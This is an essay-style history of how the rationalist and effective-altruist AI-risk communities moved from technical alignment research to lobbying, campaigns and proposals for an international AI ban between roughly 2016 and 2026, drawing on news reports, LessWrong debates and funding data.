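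The institute's campaigns for limits on AI in these years were mostly about weapons. In 2017 it released a short film, *Slaughterbots*, about small drones that hunt people down. In June 2018 it published a pledge declaring that the decision to kill a person should never be left to a machine. More than 5,000 individuals and organisations have now signed it. The campaign shows that the institute was willing to press for rules. But people can support such a pledge without believing in superintelligence, so the campaign gives little evidence of how the public would have received one about extinction.

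The most prominent call for regulation came from Elon Musk, who belonged to neither community but had read some of the same arguments and co-founded OpenAI. On 15 July 2017 he told a bipartisan meeting of US state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, reported that he wanted swift and decisive government oversight. KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* describes him urging the governors to regulate AI before it caused harm. But few organisations existed that could have followed the speech with a bill and visits to legislators' offices.

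### Carrick Flynn's run for Congress

In 2022 Flynn ran for Congress in a new Oregon district, as one of nine candidates for the Democratic nomination. He had grown up poor in the state and returned in 2020 after years at Oxford and Georgetown. Most of the money supporting him came from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist.

Flynn's campaign had little to do with AI. VanderHart (2022) reported in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district?* that Flynn's website listed job creation, universal health care and bipartisanship at the top, with pandemic preparedness below them. Flynn had helped write a pandemic prevention plan that made it into a White House proposal, but Congress dropped it from an infrastructure bill, which he gave as a key reason for running. The article mentioned his AI research as part of his past.

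Effective altruists supported Flynn enthusiastically. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, his former boss at Oxford, who was then awarding biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy, urged them to give the legal maximum of $5,800. He argued that a donation was worthwhile if Flynn's victory would do more good than $50 million given to charity. If the victory did exactly that much good, a maximum donation would break even by raising Flynn's chance of winning by about one in 8,600. One supporter estimated that individual effective altruists gave perhaps $900,000.

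Bankman-Fried's political action committee, Protect Our Future, spent far more. Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried learns crypto donations don't always win elections* puts its spending on Flynn at $11.3 million and quotes a campaign finance researcher who called this several times the previous record for one group in one House primary. A committee close to the party's leaders in Congress added nearly $1 million. In the last days of the race, Protect Our Future also spent more than $800,000 attacking Andrea Salinas, a state legislator and Flynn's main rival, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022).

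Salinas won on 17 May with about 38 per cent of the vote, and Flynn came second with about 19 per cent. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) reported $14 million in spending on Flynn's behalf, more than $1,200 for each vote. Salinas's side spent roughly a seventh as much in total, or about a fourteenth as much per vote.

The money became an issue. OPB's *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* (2022) reports that rivals attacked Flynn's backers for promoting a little-known candidate with less government experience than four of the women in the race. Flynn had voted in only two elections since turning 18 and never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city.

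One supporter thought Flynn would probably have won if he had first held local office, and was encouraged that he came second with so few local connections. The supporter guessed that more than 30 per cent of American effective altruists could have at least a one-in-five chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to a community and practised speaking to voters. That seems very optimistic, given that Flynn lost two to one despite having far more money.

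A local Democratic organiser told them that Flynn was still a mystery to voters, even though his television advertisements sometimes ran three times an hour. The organiser, who had both campaigned and lobbied, suggested lobbying legislators who already shared their aims. Committee chairs control the agenda, and an outsider who gives them reliable information can become useful. A newly elected member of Congress may wait years for that kind of influence.

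One supporter also noticed that politics had affected people's reasoning, much as one would expect from Yudkowsky's essay. A betting market had given Flynn and Salinas each about a 50 per cent chance of winning. Some effective altruists took this to mean that the vote would be close, so a little more help could decide it. But even odds can mean that nobody knows who is ahead, and Salinas won by 19 points. The supporter thought these people would have seen the difference in another context.

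Opponents did not attack Flynn for having written about superintelligence with Bostrom, which is mildly encouraging for a candidate who wants to campaign on AI. But Flynn never asked anyone to vote for him because of his work on AI, so his defeat is equally weak evidence that voters would reject such a candidate. The largest source of money for campaigns like his disappeared that November, when Bankman-Fried's company collapsed. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

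### What was missing

Early rationalists contributed mostly to research, often by commenting on other people's papers. Effective altruists paid for most of the institutions and supplied many of their staff, as well as the one candidate. Musk, who gave the loudest public warning, and the California legislators who responded were outsiders to both communities.

No early rationalist appears to have written a bill to prevent AI from causing human extinction and found a legislator to introduce it. No group organised ordinary voters around the danger on any significant scale. Legislators introduce bills in public, and a mass campaign has to attract attention to work, so either would probably have left plenty of evidence. Records of American elections are also fairly reliable, because candidates and committees have to report what they raise and spend.

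The Future of Life Institute lobbied for binding rules on AI before 2023. It pressed the European Union to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. General-purpose systems are the most likely to develop into the kind that early rationalists feared. But the institute was one small organisation, and there was nothing comparable to the lobbying that environmental groups do on climate change.

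Private advice is the kind of policy work least likely to leave a record, so there may have been much more of it than anyone has documented. An official who asked a researcher at Oxford or Georgetown about superintelligence over lunch would have had no reason to publish the conversation. If Flynn's strategy of placing people in government worked, it would also have worked quietly. A large hidden campaign for laws against dangerous AI is much less likely, since its organisers would eventually have had to ask for votes.

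## Why leading rationalists turned to law and lobbying after 2022

In 2023 MIRI stopped treating technical research as its main work and set out to persuade governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained in January 2024 that MIRI would still do some alignment research, but as a lower priority. It now sought an international agreement to stop progress towards such AI until people understood it far better and could keep it away from careless or malicious users. It also wanted to explain the danger to a wide audience to make an agreement more likely.

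### MIRI's two reasons

Bourgon wrote that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that officials and the public had responded to warnings better than MIRI had expected.

MIRI's main project had largely failed by 2020, and MIRI thought most other alignment researchers were avoiding the hardest problems. Some of its staff then became more pessimistic because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were more capable than they had expected. This suggested that people might build a world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. Yudkowsky and Soares had come to believe that people at their present level of intelligence should not be trying to align a superintelligence. Like Wei Dai, they wanted to make people more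 intelligent first and leave the problem to those smarter people.

The evidence for the second reason came from 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause their largest projects for six months. Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that governments should track every GPU sold, fear a breach of the ban more than a shooting war, and be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

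Only three months earlier, Katja Grace had asked people worried about AI to consider slowing it down. Yudkowsky's proposal went much further. His article was TIME's most visited page for a week. Traffic does not show how many readers agreed, but MIRI reported that many people outside the field had reacted quite reasonably. According to Transformer, the article recruited John Sherman, a video producer in Baltimore who had known nothing about AI. He now runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction.

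MIRI was also pleased with the response to Yudkowsky's interview that February on the podcast *Bankless*. In it, he wondered aloud how the United States and China might come to sign a treaty to use nuclear weapons on Russia if Russia built too large a GPU cluster. He withdrew the remark, but three years later he was still denying that he had proposed "nuking datacenters".

In 2013 Muehlhauser and Shulman expected leaders to rely on well-known experts, few of whom were then worried. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In January MIRI would not have predicted the scene at a US Senate AI forum that Bourgon attended later that year. Chuck Schumer,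 the majority leader, opened the forum by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", rationalist slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, while senators and their staff took notes.

Bourgon did not claim that a senator who took notes had promised to vote for anything. He thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us" and chose it because every other plan he knew of looked worse. As in the invented example of a law and a careful team, a small chance of passing a law is worth pursuing once the technical alternative looks nearly hopeless.

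Later polls support the second reason for regulation in general. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, mandatory safety standards were more popular than any other option. But the institute campaigns for such rules, and voters give up nothing by picking an option from a list. People are less worried about extinction itself, which came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites.

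### Asking for a worldwide shutdown

MIRI (2024) described its plan in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, which its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, wrote that May. MIRI aimed to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI everywhere. It wanted above all to reach policymakers and their staff. It also hoped to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the general public, because elected officials want to please voters.

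Much of MIRI's earlier distrust of politics survives in this plan. Duleba expected ordinary legislators to bargain any bill down into an ineffective compromise. MIRI thought they would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and to stay within the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider respectable. MIRI refused and chose to say bluntly what it believed, even if that meant losing some invitations. Duleba wrote that many other organisations were already making deals and softening their message, and that some of their staff privately agreed with MIRI.

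A legislator willing to require safety tests but not a shutdown gets little help from an organisation that asks only for a shutdown. MIRI also had a smaller request, which was that governments and AI companies build an "off switch". By this it meant the legal powers and technical controls to stop dangerous projects quickly if officials later decided they had to. An official can support an off switch without believing that anyone should use it yet.

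MIRI also said it would leave organising protests or a grassroots campaign to others, although some of its staff joined protests as individuals. It asked readers to talk to friends and family about the danger and to vote with it in mind.

Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, added a note to the January announcement disagreeing with the new priorities. Thiergart accepted that MIRI could help push for regulation in the short term, but thought research was what it did best. Regulators would need safety standards and ways to measure whether an AI met them, and Thiergart argued that somebody outside the AI companies had to develop these. Thiergart also wanted MIRI to present technical evidence to scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, rather than philosophical arguments to the public. Over the next one to three years, Thiergart expected more from influencing the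 companies than from new laws.

Thiergart's objection was not a defense of the old aversion to politics, since the research was partly meant for regulators. Some of that research went ahead because MIRI set up a technical governance team to study how officials could enforce limits on AI.

MIRI also had to find people for its new work. On the EA Forum, one reader of its announcement asked whether staff probably hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could switch to outreach. MIRI's communications team had two members at the start of 2024, according to MIRI's review of that year. Harlan Stewart, who joined soon afterwards, reported in the April newsletter that the team was growing. By early 2026 Soares had co-written a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he and Yudkowsky had met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. In March Soares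 spoke at a protest in San Francisco that drew at most a couple of hundred people.

### Yudkowsky's case for law

Yudkowsky gave his fullest argument for law in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he posted on LessWrong on 13 April 2026, three days after the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's house. It became one of the site's most popular posts of the past year. He had to explain why someone who thinks AI companies may kill everyone should support a treaty that governments would back with force, but oppose private violence against the companies.

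His answer depends on predictability. If governments announce that they will close any data centre above a certain size, a company can avoid force by not building one. If the ban works, governments may never have to use force. People can't avoid a private attacker's violence in the same way, because nobody knows whom he will attack next or what would satisfy him. Private violence also fails to stop AI, since an attack on one executive leaves other companies and countries free to carry on.

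He also held that the reach of a harm should determine which level of government deals with it. A town can regulate what hurts only its residents, and a country can deal with harm that stays inside its borders. A superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so a ban has to be international. This was why he had told American politicians that a national ban on new data centres would not protect Americans.

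One reader thought this undervalued local action. If a government closed the leading company's laboratory, the others might need months to catch up, and diplomats could use that time. A local law may also encourage similar laws elsewhere. Another reader replied that some local efforts help build an international coalition and others make it harder. The politicians' own amendment was the kind that helps, because refusing to export chips to countries without similar rules pressures them to adopt such rules.

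A Russian reader questioned whether lawful force is always predictable. The reader wrote that Russia made it a felony to call the war against Ukraine a war, and that its legislators word laws so broadly that everyone breaks some of them, which lets officials punish whomever they like. A citizen cannot avoid such force by obeying the law, so Yudkowsky's distinction works only where courts and police follow the rules. But a treaty on AI would bind governments, and the same reader noted that technology companies complied when Russia ordered them to block customers who used software to evade censorship. A state without the rule of law might still be able to enforce a ban if its leader wanted one.

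Other readers doubted that governments would act in time. One pointed out that states have usually restricted a weapon only after seeing what it could do. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests followed the Cuban missile crisis, and news reports of the 1988 gas attack on Halabja helped lead to the ban on chemical weapons. This reader expected no serious limits on superintelligence before a clear disaster, and advised people to have bills ready when one came. The bills would be useless if the first disaster killed everyone, as Yudkowsky fears, but very useful if a smaller one came first. MIRI's off switch also relies on the possibility of a smaller disaster coming first.

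One reader proposed an approach that would need no new legislation. Under existing US law, a working design for a nuclear weapon is secret from the moment anyone produces it, whatever information they used. The reader argued that if an AI model can produce such a design, officials might have to treat the model as a state secret, though it is doubtful that they would agree.

### Had Yudkowsky stopped being a libertarian?

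A man who had called himself a small-"l" libertarian was asking governments to track every GPU. The request is surprising, but it fits a principle most libertarians accept, that a state may use force to stop somebody from killing people. If building a superintelligence would kill everyone, that principle justifies a ban, so libertarians who objected would dispute the danger.

The case for the ban is also compatible with his belief that government action goes wrong about nine times in ten. A botched housing policy may be worse than none, but if the alternative is extinction, a one-in-ten chance of success is worth a great deal. Even a clumsy ban may delay the danger. One person who answered readers' questions for MIRI wrote that without the belief that nobody would solve alignment in time, "I'd indeed be much less gung-ho about government intervention."

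So the ban mostly applies his old principles to an extreme case, but he has had to relax two of his beliefs about governments. In the 2008 chapter, he treated halting a technology as usually requiring everybody's consent. In the TIME article, he instead proposes that a coalition of powerful states impose the ban on any country that refuses. That assumes rival governments can cooperate well enough to enforce it.

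Officials would also have to decide when to lift the ban, and MIRI conceded that they may find it hard to tell when it is safe to go ahead. Soares suggested that researchers stop trying to build AGI and instead work on enhancing human intelligence or copying human minds into computers, where he thought the dangers were smaller and success was easier to recognise. That would make the officials' job easier, but they would still have to enforce the ban for decades without letting it lapse or using it as an excuse to control computing for other purposes. A libertarian has good reason to worry about that, but Yudkowsky admitted that libertarian literature had given him too low an opinion of politicians, which suggests he had partly changed his mind about officials as well.

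### Law without elections?

Soon after Yudkowsky's essay appeared, Kuperman complained in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that many people on LessWrong liked the idea of a strict law but thought electoral politics pointless or even harmful. They seemed to expect politicians to notice the danger by themselves and do the right thing.

Kuperman gave examples of popular policies that Congress had not passed. Most Americans had supported legal marijuana since 2013, but federal law still prohibited it. Since 1999, more Americans had favoured ending the embargo on Cuba than keeping it, but it was still in place. People had known for decades that asbestos causes cancer, but the government did not ban its most familiar form until 2024. In Kuperman's view, members of Congress act when an issue threatens their re-election. Fear for their own lives would not be enough to make them act,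 because even AI researchers disagree about the danger and AI companies would lobby hard. They also have little reason to worry about losing their jobs to AI, since an AI cannot legally run for office.

These examples show that public support alone is not enough, but they are not very encouraging about campaigns either. Marijuana had organised campaigners and majority support for thirteen years. MIRI's researchers had given a median estimate of nine years from 2023 until AGI, which would leave AI campaigners less time.

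The first commenter was confused about whom Kuperman was arguing against. LessWrong already had posts asking readers to support particular candidates, including Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener, a state senator in California. MIRI, the Center for AI Policy and the British campaign group ControlAI were trying to influence legislators. Kuperman answered that the dismissive attitude was real and that he had encountered it on LessWrong. Both could be right, since a few organisations can do a lot of political work while many of their sympathisers remain sceptical of it. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that there was still "a sort of anti-politics" in AI safety.

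Another commenter objected to Kuperman's own project, a campaign for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz to run for president. The commenter invented an example in which lobbying gives the likely winners a 10 per cent chance of accepting a treaty, while a campaign for a sympathetic outsider has a 1 per cent chance of electing that person, which makes lobbying ten times as good. Kuperman replied that people could do both, and that politicians would ignore lobbyists until a campaign showed that voters cared. If a long-shot campaign influenced the other candidates enough to raise the chance of a treaty from 10 to 12 per cent, that would be worth more than its own 1 per cent chance of winning.

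### The 2026 elections

AI safety did become a campaign issue in 2026, and it brought in far more money than Kuperman's project could have. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two opposing networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future, whose donors included OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and two prominent investors, wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Public First, which had significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards.

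Their biggest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district that June. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a rejection of the cause, even though its supporters had spent the most on Bores. Carrick Flynn had lost in Oregon in 2022 with similar sums behind him, but his campaign had barely mentioned AI, whereas both leading candidates in New York made a point of their support for AI safety.

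In November the Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributed some of their victories partly to anger about data centres. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In South Carolina's Senate race, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

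AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats, but it is hard to tell how much this changed. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, so the swing towards the Democrats probably mattered more than anyone's position on AI. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million, and that most of the money spent in races where it could matter went to losing candidates. White argued that the cryptocurrency groups owe much of their influence to legislators' fear of them, and that their losses have weakened it. If that applies to AI money too, legislators can now support regulation with less fear of Leading the Future.

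Early rationalists can take only limited credit for any of this. Much of the money for stronger safeguards came from an AI company, and the voters who rejected data centres may not have heard of superintelligence. By Yudkowsky's own rule, a county that refuses a data centre does nothing about data centres abroad.

### Research still got most of the money

The Center for AI Policy asked Congress for strong rules and said openly that AI could cause a catastrophe. In about two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. They drafted a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI to get a licence and have independent auditors evaluate their models. Legislators' offices accepted the centre's changes to three other bills. The centre also endorsed two candidates for Congress. One of them, the Republican Tom Kean Jr., later questioned AI companies about their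 security promises in words that resembled the centre's own. The centre closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

One former employee blamed both the centre and its funders. The centre had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lost two founding members early. Funders also seemed to demand much more of advocates than of researchers. Less than 3 per cent of funding for AI safety went to advocacy. More than ten fellowships trained researchers, while none trained advocates, and the major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. The employee admitted that nobody really knew how much the centre had achieved.

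Funders were wary of political campaigns for reasons that the early rationalists would have recognised. A bad campaign can make an issue partisan or lock in a bad law, whereas failed research only wastes effort. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that people did not even agree on whether speeding up AI would be good or bad. By 2023 he tentatively supported some policies. Tax law also discouraged donors, because Americans cannot deduct gifts to groups that mainly lobby, and many foundations cannot fund such groups at all.

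The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, made a similar complaint in a mid-2026 essay. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that US AI governance had about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Funders who value new ideas tend to see a second meeting with the same official as a waste, though officials may need to hear an argument several times, from different people, before they believe it. The writer, who runs an advocacy group, acknowledged in the essay having an interest in this conclusion. Forty members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or losing control of AI, up from a handful in early 2023, but the writer counted only about three who would push for safety even to their own disadvantage.

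CeSIA's head also admitted softening the message. The think tank had once removed the page about risks from its website to look more respectable, and later regretted it. On another occasion, about ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, prepared a joint statement for an international consultation without naming a single risk, because they feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would ignore the rest. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own statement.

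Alfour (2026) was much angrier about this habit in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, published that February. Gabriel Alfour had designed ControlAI's campaign to tell legislators directly about extinction risk, and experts had warned him that politicians would not listen to talk of superintelligence or binding rules. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign. Alfour concluded that most politicians had never heard the argument. He accused the AI safety community of inventing one clever alternative after another to avoid telling them, and of being "10 years too late" as a result.

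A LessWrong reader checked the list of supporters and found about 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons on it. The other supporters sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The reader looked up five of the 35 and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. Another parliamentary motion about AI had attracted 33 signatures, so 35 was not obviously impressive. The list refutes the experts who said that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction, but it does not show that the signatories would vote for a costly law, or that ControlAI's method works better than testing AI models or advising regulators.

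By 2026 many leaders in the field agreed with the advocates. That February, 59 attendees of a private meeting on threats to human existence let its organisers publish their answers to a survey. Their median estimate was a 25 per cent chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. When asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, they most often chose advocacy, policy and work on companies. Only 15 per cent chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen.

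The organisers had chosen whom to invite, and critics said that the guests came mostly from one circle and had received reading that favoured certain priorities. The answers also show that support for advocacy no longer depended on the early rationalists' main fear, a takeover by misaligned AI. On average, the respondents wanted slightly fewer resources for preventing such a takeover and considerably more for preventing people from using AI to seize power. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI.

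### The case against the turn to politics

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that none of the campaigners except Yudkowsky has a good explanation of why slower progress would be more careful. Yudkowsky's plan is to wait for people to become more intelligent. This is a fair criticism of anybody who asks for a delay without saying what should happen during it. But campaigners usually answer that alignment researchers would have longer to work, which at least explains how a delay could help. MIRI can rely less on this answer than others can, because Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers would succeed even with more time. Their case for a ban therefore depends heavily on human enhancement.

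Political work can also make enemies. Some advocates worked closely with the Biden administration, which issued an executive order on AI in 2023. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, one participant thought this work alone had turned Republicans against ideas they had been neutral on. Another, who had spoken to many Republican staff, disagreed, saying that they were still open to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting for President Trump's position. But the second participant also called it careless to push for an order that only one party supported, and advised advocates to back only bills with sponsors from both. The first replied that the order had seemed good at the time, partly because it drew attention to safety tests. The advice to win over both parties is about how to lobby and doesn't weaken the case for lobbying.

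Some of MIRI's readers disputed its first reason. One thought that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment and that many of them shared the same assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. Physicists in the late nineteenth century had similarly spent decades looking for the ether, the supposed carrier of light, because they all believed in absolute rest. Einstein made rapid progress by giving up that assumption. This reader did not oppose policy work but feared that it would draw away people who might have found a new approach.

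Another reader worried that MIRI could hurt its reputation by telling everyone that alignment was extremely hard. If researchers then seemed to make progress, officials might stop listening to MIRI about other dangers, even if the progress was an illusion. Someone replied that MIRI should say what it believed anyway, and that if alignment turned out to be easier, people should trust MIRI less and listen to those who had been right. A MIRI staff member had already drafted almost the same answer.

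## Did these attitudes delay advocacy?

When Gabriel Alfour accused the AI safety community of being ten years too late, he was making the delay claim in an angry form. As an argument, it needs four premises:

1. Officials or voters would have listened to people who asked for limits on AI before 2023.
2. The community had the people and the money to ask.
3. Its attitudes kept it from asking, and without them it would have asked.
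4. An earlier start would have changed something, such as a law or the size of the risk.

Even strong attitudes made little difference if nobody would have listened to advocates or nobody could have paid for their work, but critics mostly argue about the attitudes. The effect may also vary by group, because MIRI and the effective altruists avoided advocacy for partly different reasons.

### What participants remembered

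People in and around the community discussed the question in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a public issue. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, a LessWrong reader of at least ten years who had never posted before asked why nobody had started preparing to persuade the public ten or fifteen years earlier. The poster imagined media training, teaching materials and paid policy advocates between 2010 and 2020. The poster also thought twenty years would have been long enough to place a generation of sympathetic people in government, much as the Federalist Society has done for conservative lawyers in the United States, and guessed that this would have been much easier than training alignment researchers.

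One answer that directly supports the delay claim came from the organiser of the volunteers who built AI Safety Info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers. The organiser said that the movement had "dropped the ball pretty hard on basic prep". By the organiser's account, it had few doers compared with thinkers, and the thinkers had very little faith in public discussion and sometimes discouraged the doers from trying to reach a broad audience.

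The organiser reported first-hand that some people's opinions held back other people's work, but gave no names or dates. The report is also about speaking to the public rather than to the government, and someone who expects newspapers to distort the argument may still be willing to brief a senator.

Another participant thought the field had been tiny, and listed what the members best suited to advocacy had done. Rob Miles had explained AI safety on YouTube since 2017, and Kelsey Piper had written for Vox since 2018. Jason Matheny had helped lead the task force that wrote the US government's 2016 research plan for AI, and then founded CSET. The participant said the alternative was to turn technical researchers into press officers, and most of them were "computer science nerds with no particular talent at talking to people". The participant also argued that for fifteen years ordinary people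 had cared far more about the economy and health care than about AI, and that any plan would have become outdated every couple of years because nobody knew which requests or counterarguments advocates would need.

These examples count against a general aversion to public work, at least from about 2016. But they all involve explaining or advising, and none involves pressing for a law.

A researcher who had joined an AI company described deliberately choosing to advise people who made important decisions. The researcher had expected alignment to become a mainstream subject and the quality of discussion to fall, and saw no good way to prevent that, so advising seemed more useful. The speed of the change was a surprise. The researcher had assumed that the community would ask for more and more as it gradually convinced people, and in hindsight would have wanted some "huge asks" ready.

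Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had expected the change. He had long thought Google would treat language models as a threat to its search business once they did well enough on a standard test of knowledge, and in 2022 he expected this to happen the following year. He had also noticed well-connected guests at a rich person's party becoming anxious about AI. He cut back his technical work and started writing for wider audiences. He held one finished paper for months until GPT-4 came out, and thought he had perhaps published another a year too early. So even someone eager to do outreach thought its timing depended on progress in AI.

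One participant rejected the question's premise and thought that communication had gone well. This person said that top researchers and companies took extinction seriously, newspapers were sympathetic, and the British government was paying for safety research, and credited all of this to twenty years of groundwork by rationalists and effective altruists. In the participant's view, it looked like utter failure only to someone who agreed with Yudkowsky that nothing short of a strict treaty would be enough. That is a good defence of the groundwork, but the community could have spread the idea well and still been slow to ask for rules, which is what the delay claim is about.

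Someone else complained of "massive hindsight bias", arguing that the world had followed one of many possible paths and that people could easily have prepared for the wrong one. The original poster agreed and added a note at the top saying that the question was not meant to blame anyone. The objection is a fair defence of people's judgement, but a reasonable decision can still cause a delay. The alternative was also visible at the time, since Wei Dai had been urging MIRI to publicise the danger since 2004.

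### Would anyone have listened?

The best-documented test took place in Washington in 2016. In a comment under Katja Grace's essay on slowing down AI, Carl Shulman wrote that near the end of the Obama administration, the president asked scientific advisers what to make of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decided not to pay attention to it because it was not an immediate threat. Shulman, whom LessWrong's *Carl Shulman* page describes as a research fellow at MIRI, gave no source for the story. When a questioner later asked whether he had changed his mind since his exchange with Grace, he defended the same position in an answer posted under his name on the EA Forum.

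Public records support most of it. In October 2016 *Wired* published an interview in which Scott Dadich asked Obama about Musk's and Bostrom's worries, naming both men, as the Future of Humanity Institute noted. Obama joked about machines drugging people to keep them fat and happy, but said that "based on talking to my top science advisers", he thought this was still a reasonably long way off, according to Dice's *Obama Talks Artificial Intelligence, Jobs* (2016). Futurism's *Obama* quotes his instruction to his national security team to worry less for now about machines taking over the world and more about hostile people breaking into computer systems.

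The National Science and Technology Council set out the official position the same month in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Officials had held five public workshops and received 161 responses to a request for information. They concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", partly because they agreed with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. They also thought the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and fund research on longer-term capabilities.

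So Shulman was right that the White House considered the danger and set it aside, largely because it seemed remote. But these records do not show that Obama asked anyone about the book. "Not pay attention" is also a little strong, because officials recommended research, and Obama thought it somewhat prudent to consider benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. He expected general intelligence to take perhaps three to five decades, if it arrived at all, and thought future generations would see it coming and figure it out.

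White House officials had reported that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, suspected that the officials knew this was an underestimate but did not want to alarm the public. If he was right, the published documents make officials look less worried than they were.

The responses to the request for information help explain the result. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints passages from many of them. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading society of AI researchers, wanted urgent research on safety. But it told the government that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it, and that nobody should curtail research because of false perceptions of a threat. Another professional group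 wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

In 2013 Muehlhauser and Shulman hoped that leaders would find and consult the best-informed people. In 2016 leaders did consult experts, who mostly told them not to worry. Shulman concluded in 2022 that public fear would achieve little until scientists and officials changed their minds.

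MIRI and Bostrom's institute had both sent in responses, so their attitudes did not stop them from advising a government that asked. But in the passages that MIRI reprinted, neither asked for limits on developers. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, wanted AI researchers to learn to look for ways their systems could fail, as computer security experts do. Bostrom's institute proposed four research topics, including how to make sure people could interrupt an AI. MIRI called the government's conclusions "very promising", which makes sense for an organisation that mainly wanted research. The episode is therefore good evidence of how officials responded to a warning in 2016, but weaker evidence of how they would have responded to a bill and persistent lobbying.

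In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) credited language models with changing minds by 2023. President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI, Britain was holding an international summit, and Congress was discussing legislation. All this followed soon after the models became impressive, which suggested to Barnett that the models, rather than any special push by effective altruists, had prompted it.

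Some of his readers gave the movement more credit. One pointed out that years of work had made the danger a respectable topic, so that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio could read the arguments and speak openly about their own concerns. Both explanations can be right. ChatGPT led officials to start asking questions when they did, and some of the answers they received were about extinction because of the earlier books and papers.

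Another reader, SammyDMartin, thought that rationalists had misread the years of government inaction. To someone who already found the danger obvious in 2021, the inaction looked like proof that governments were incapable. A simpler explanation was that officials had not yet understood the evidence. This supports the claim that rationalists' attitudes delayed advocacy if a good briefing could have made officials understand. But in 2016 officials had access to the argument, which most experts disputed, and they seem to have needed to see the technology work before they were convinced.

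### People, money and skill

Money was scarce until near the end of the period. By January 2019, Open Philanthropy could commit $11 million a year to a single think tank, and a tenth of that would have paid for a small lobbying group. From then on, a lack of money can't explain why there was so little advocacy. Either funders chose not to pay for it, or nobody suitable asked them to.

Funders' preferences are only partly an alternative to the claim that these attitudes delayed advocacy, because Open Philanthropy, which had a large budget, shared the worry that regulation might be premature and backfire. Tax law is a separate cause, since it limits what charities and foundations can spend on lobbying. The Center for AI Policy still blamed funders' caution for its troubles in 2025, so that caution outlasted MIRI's change of mind.

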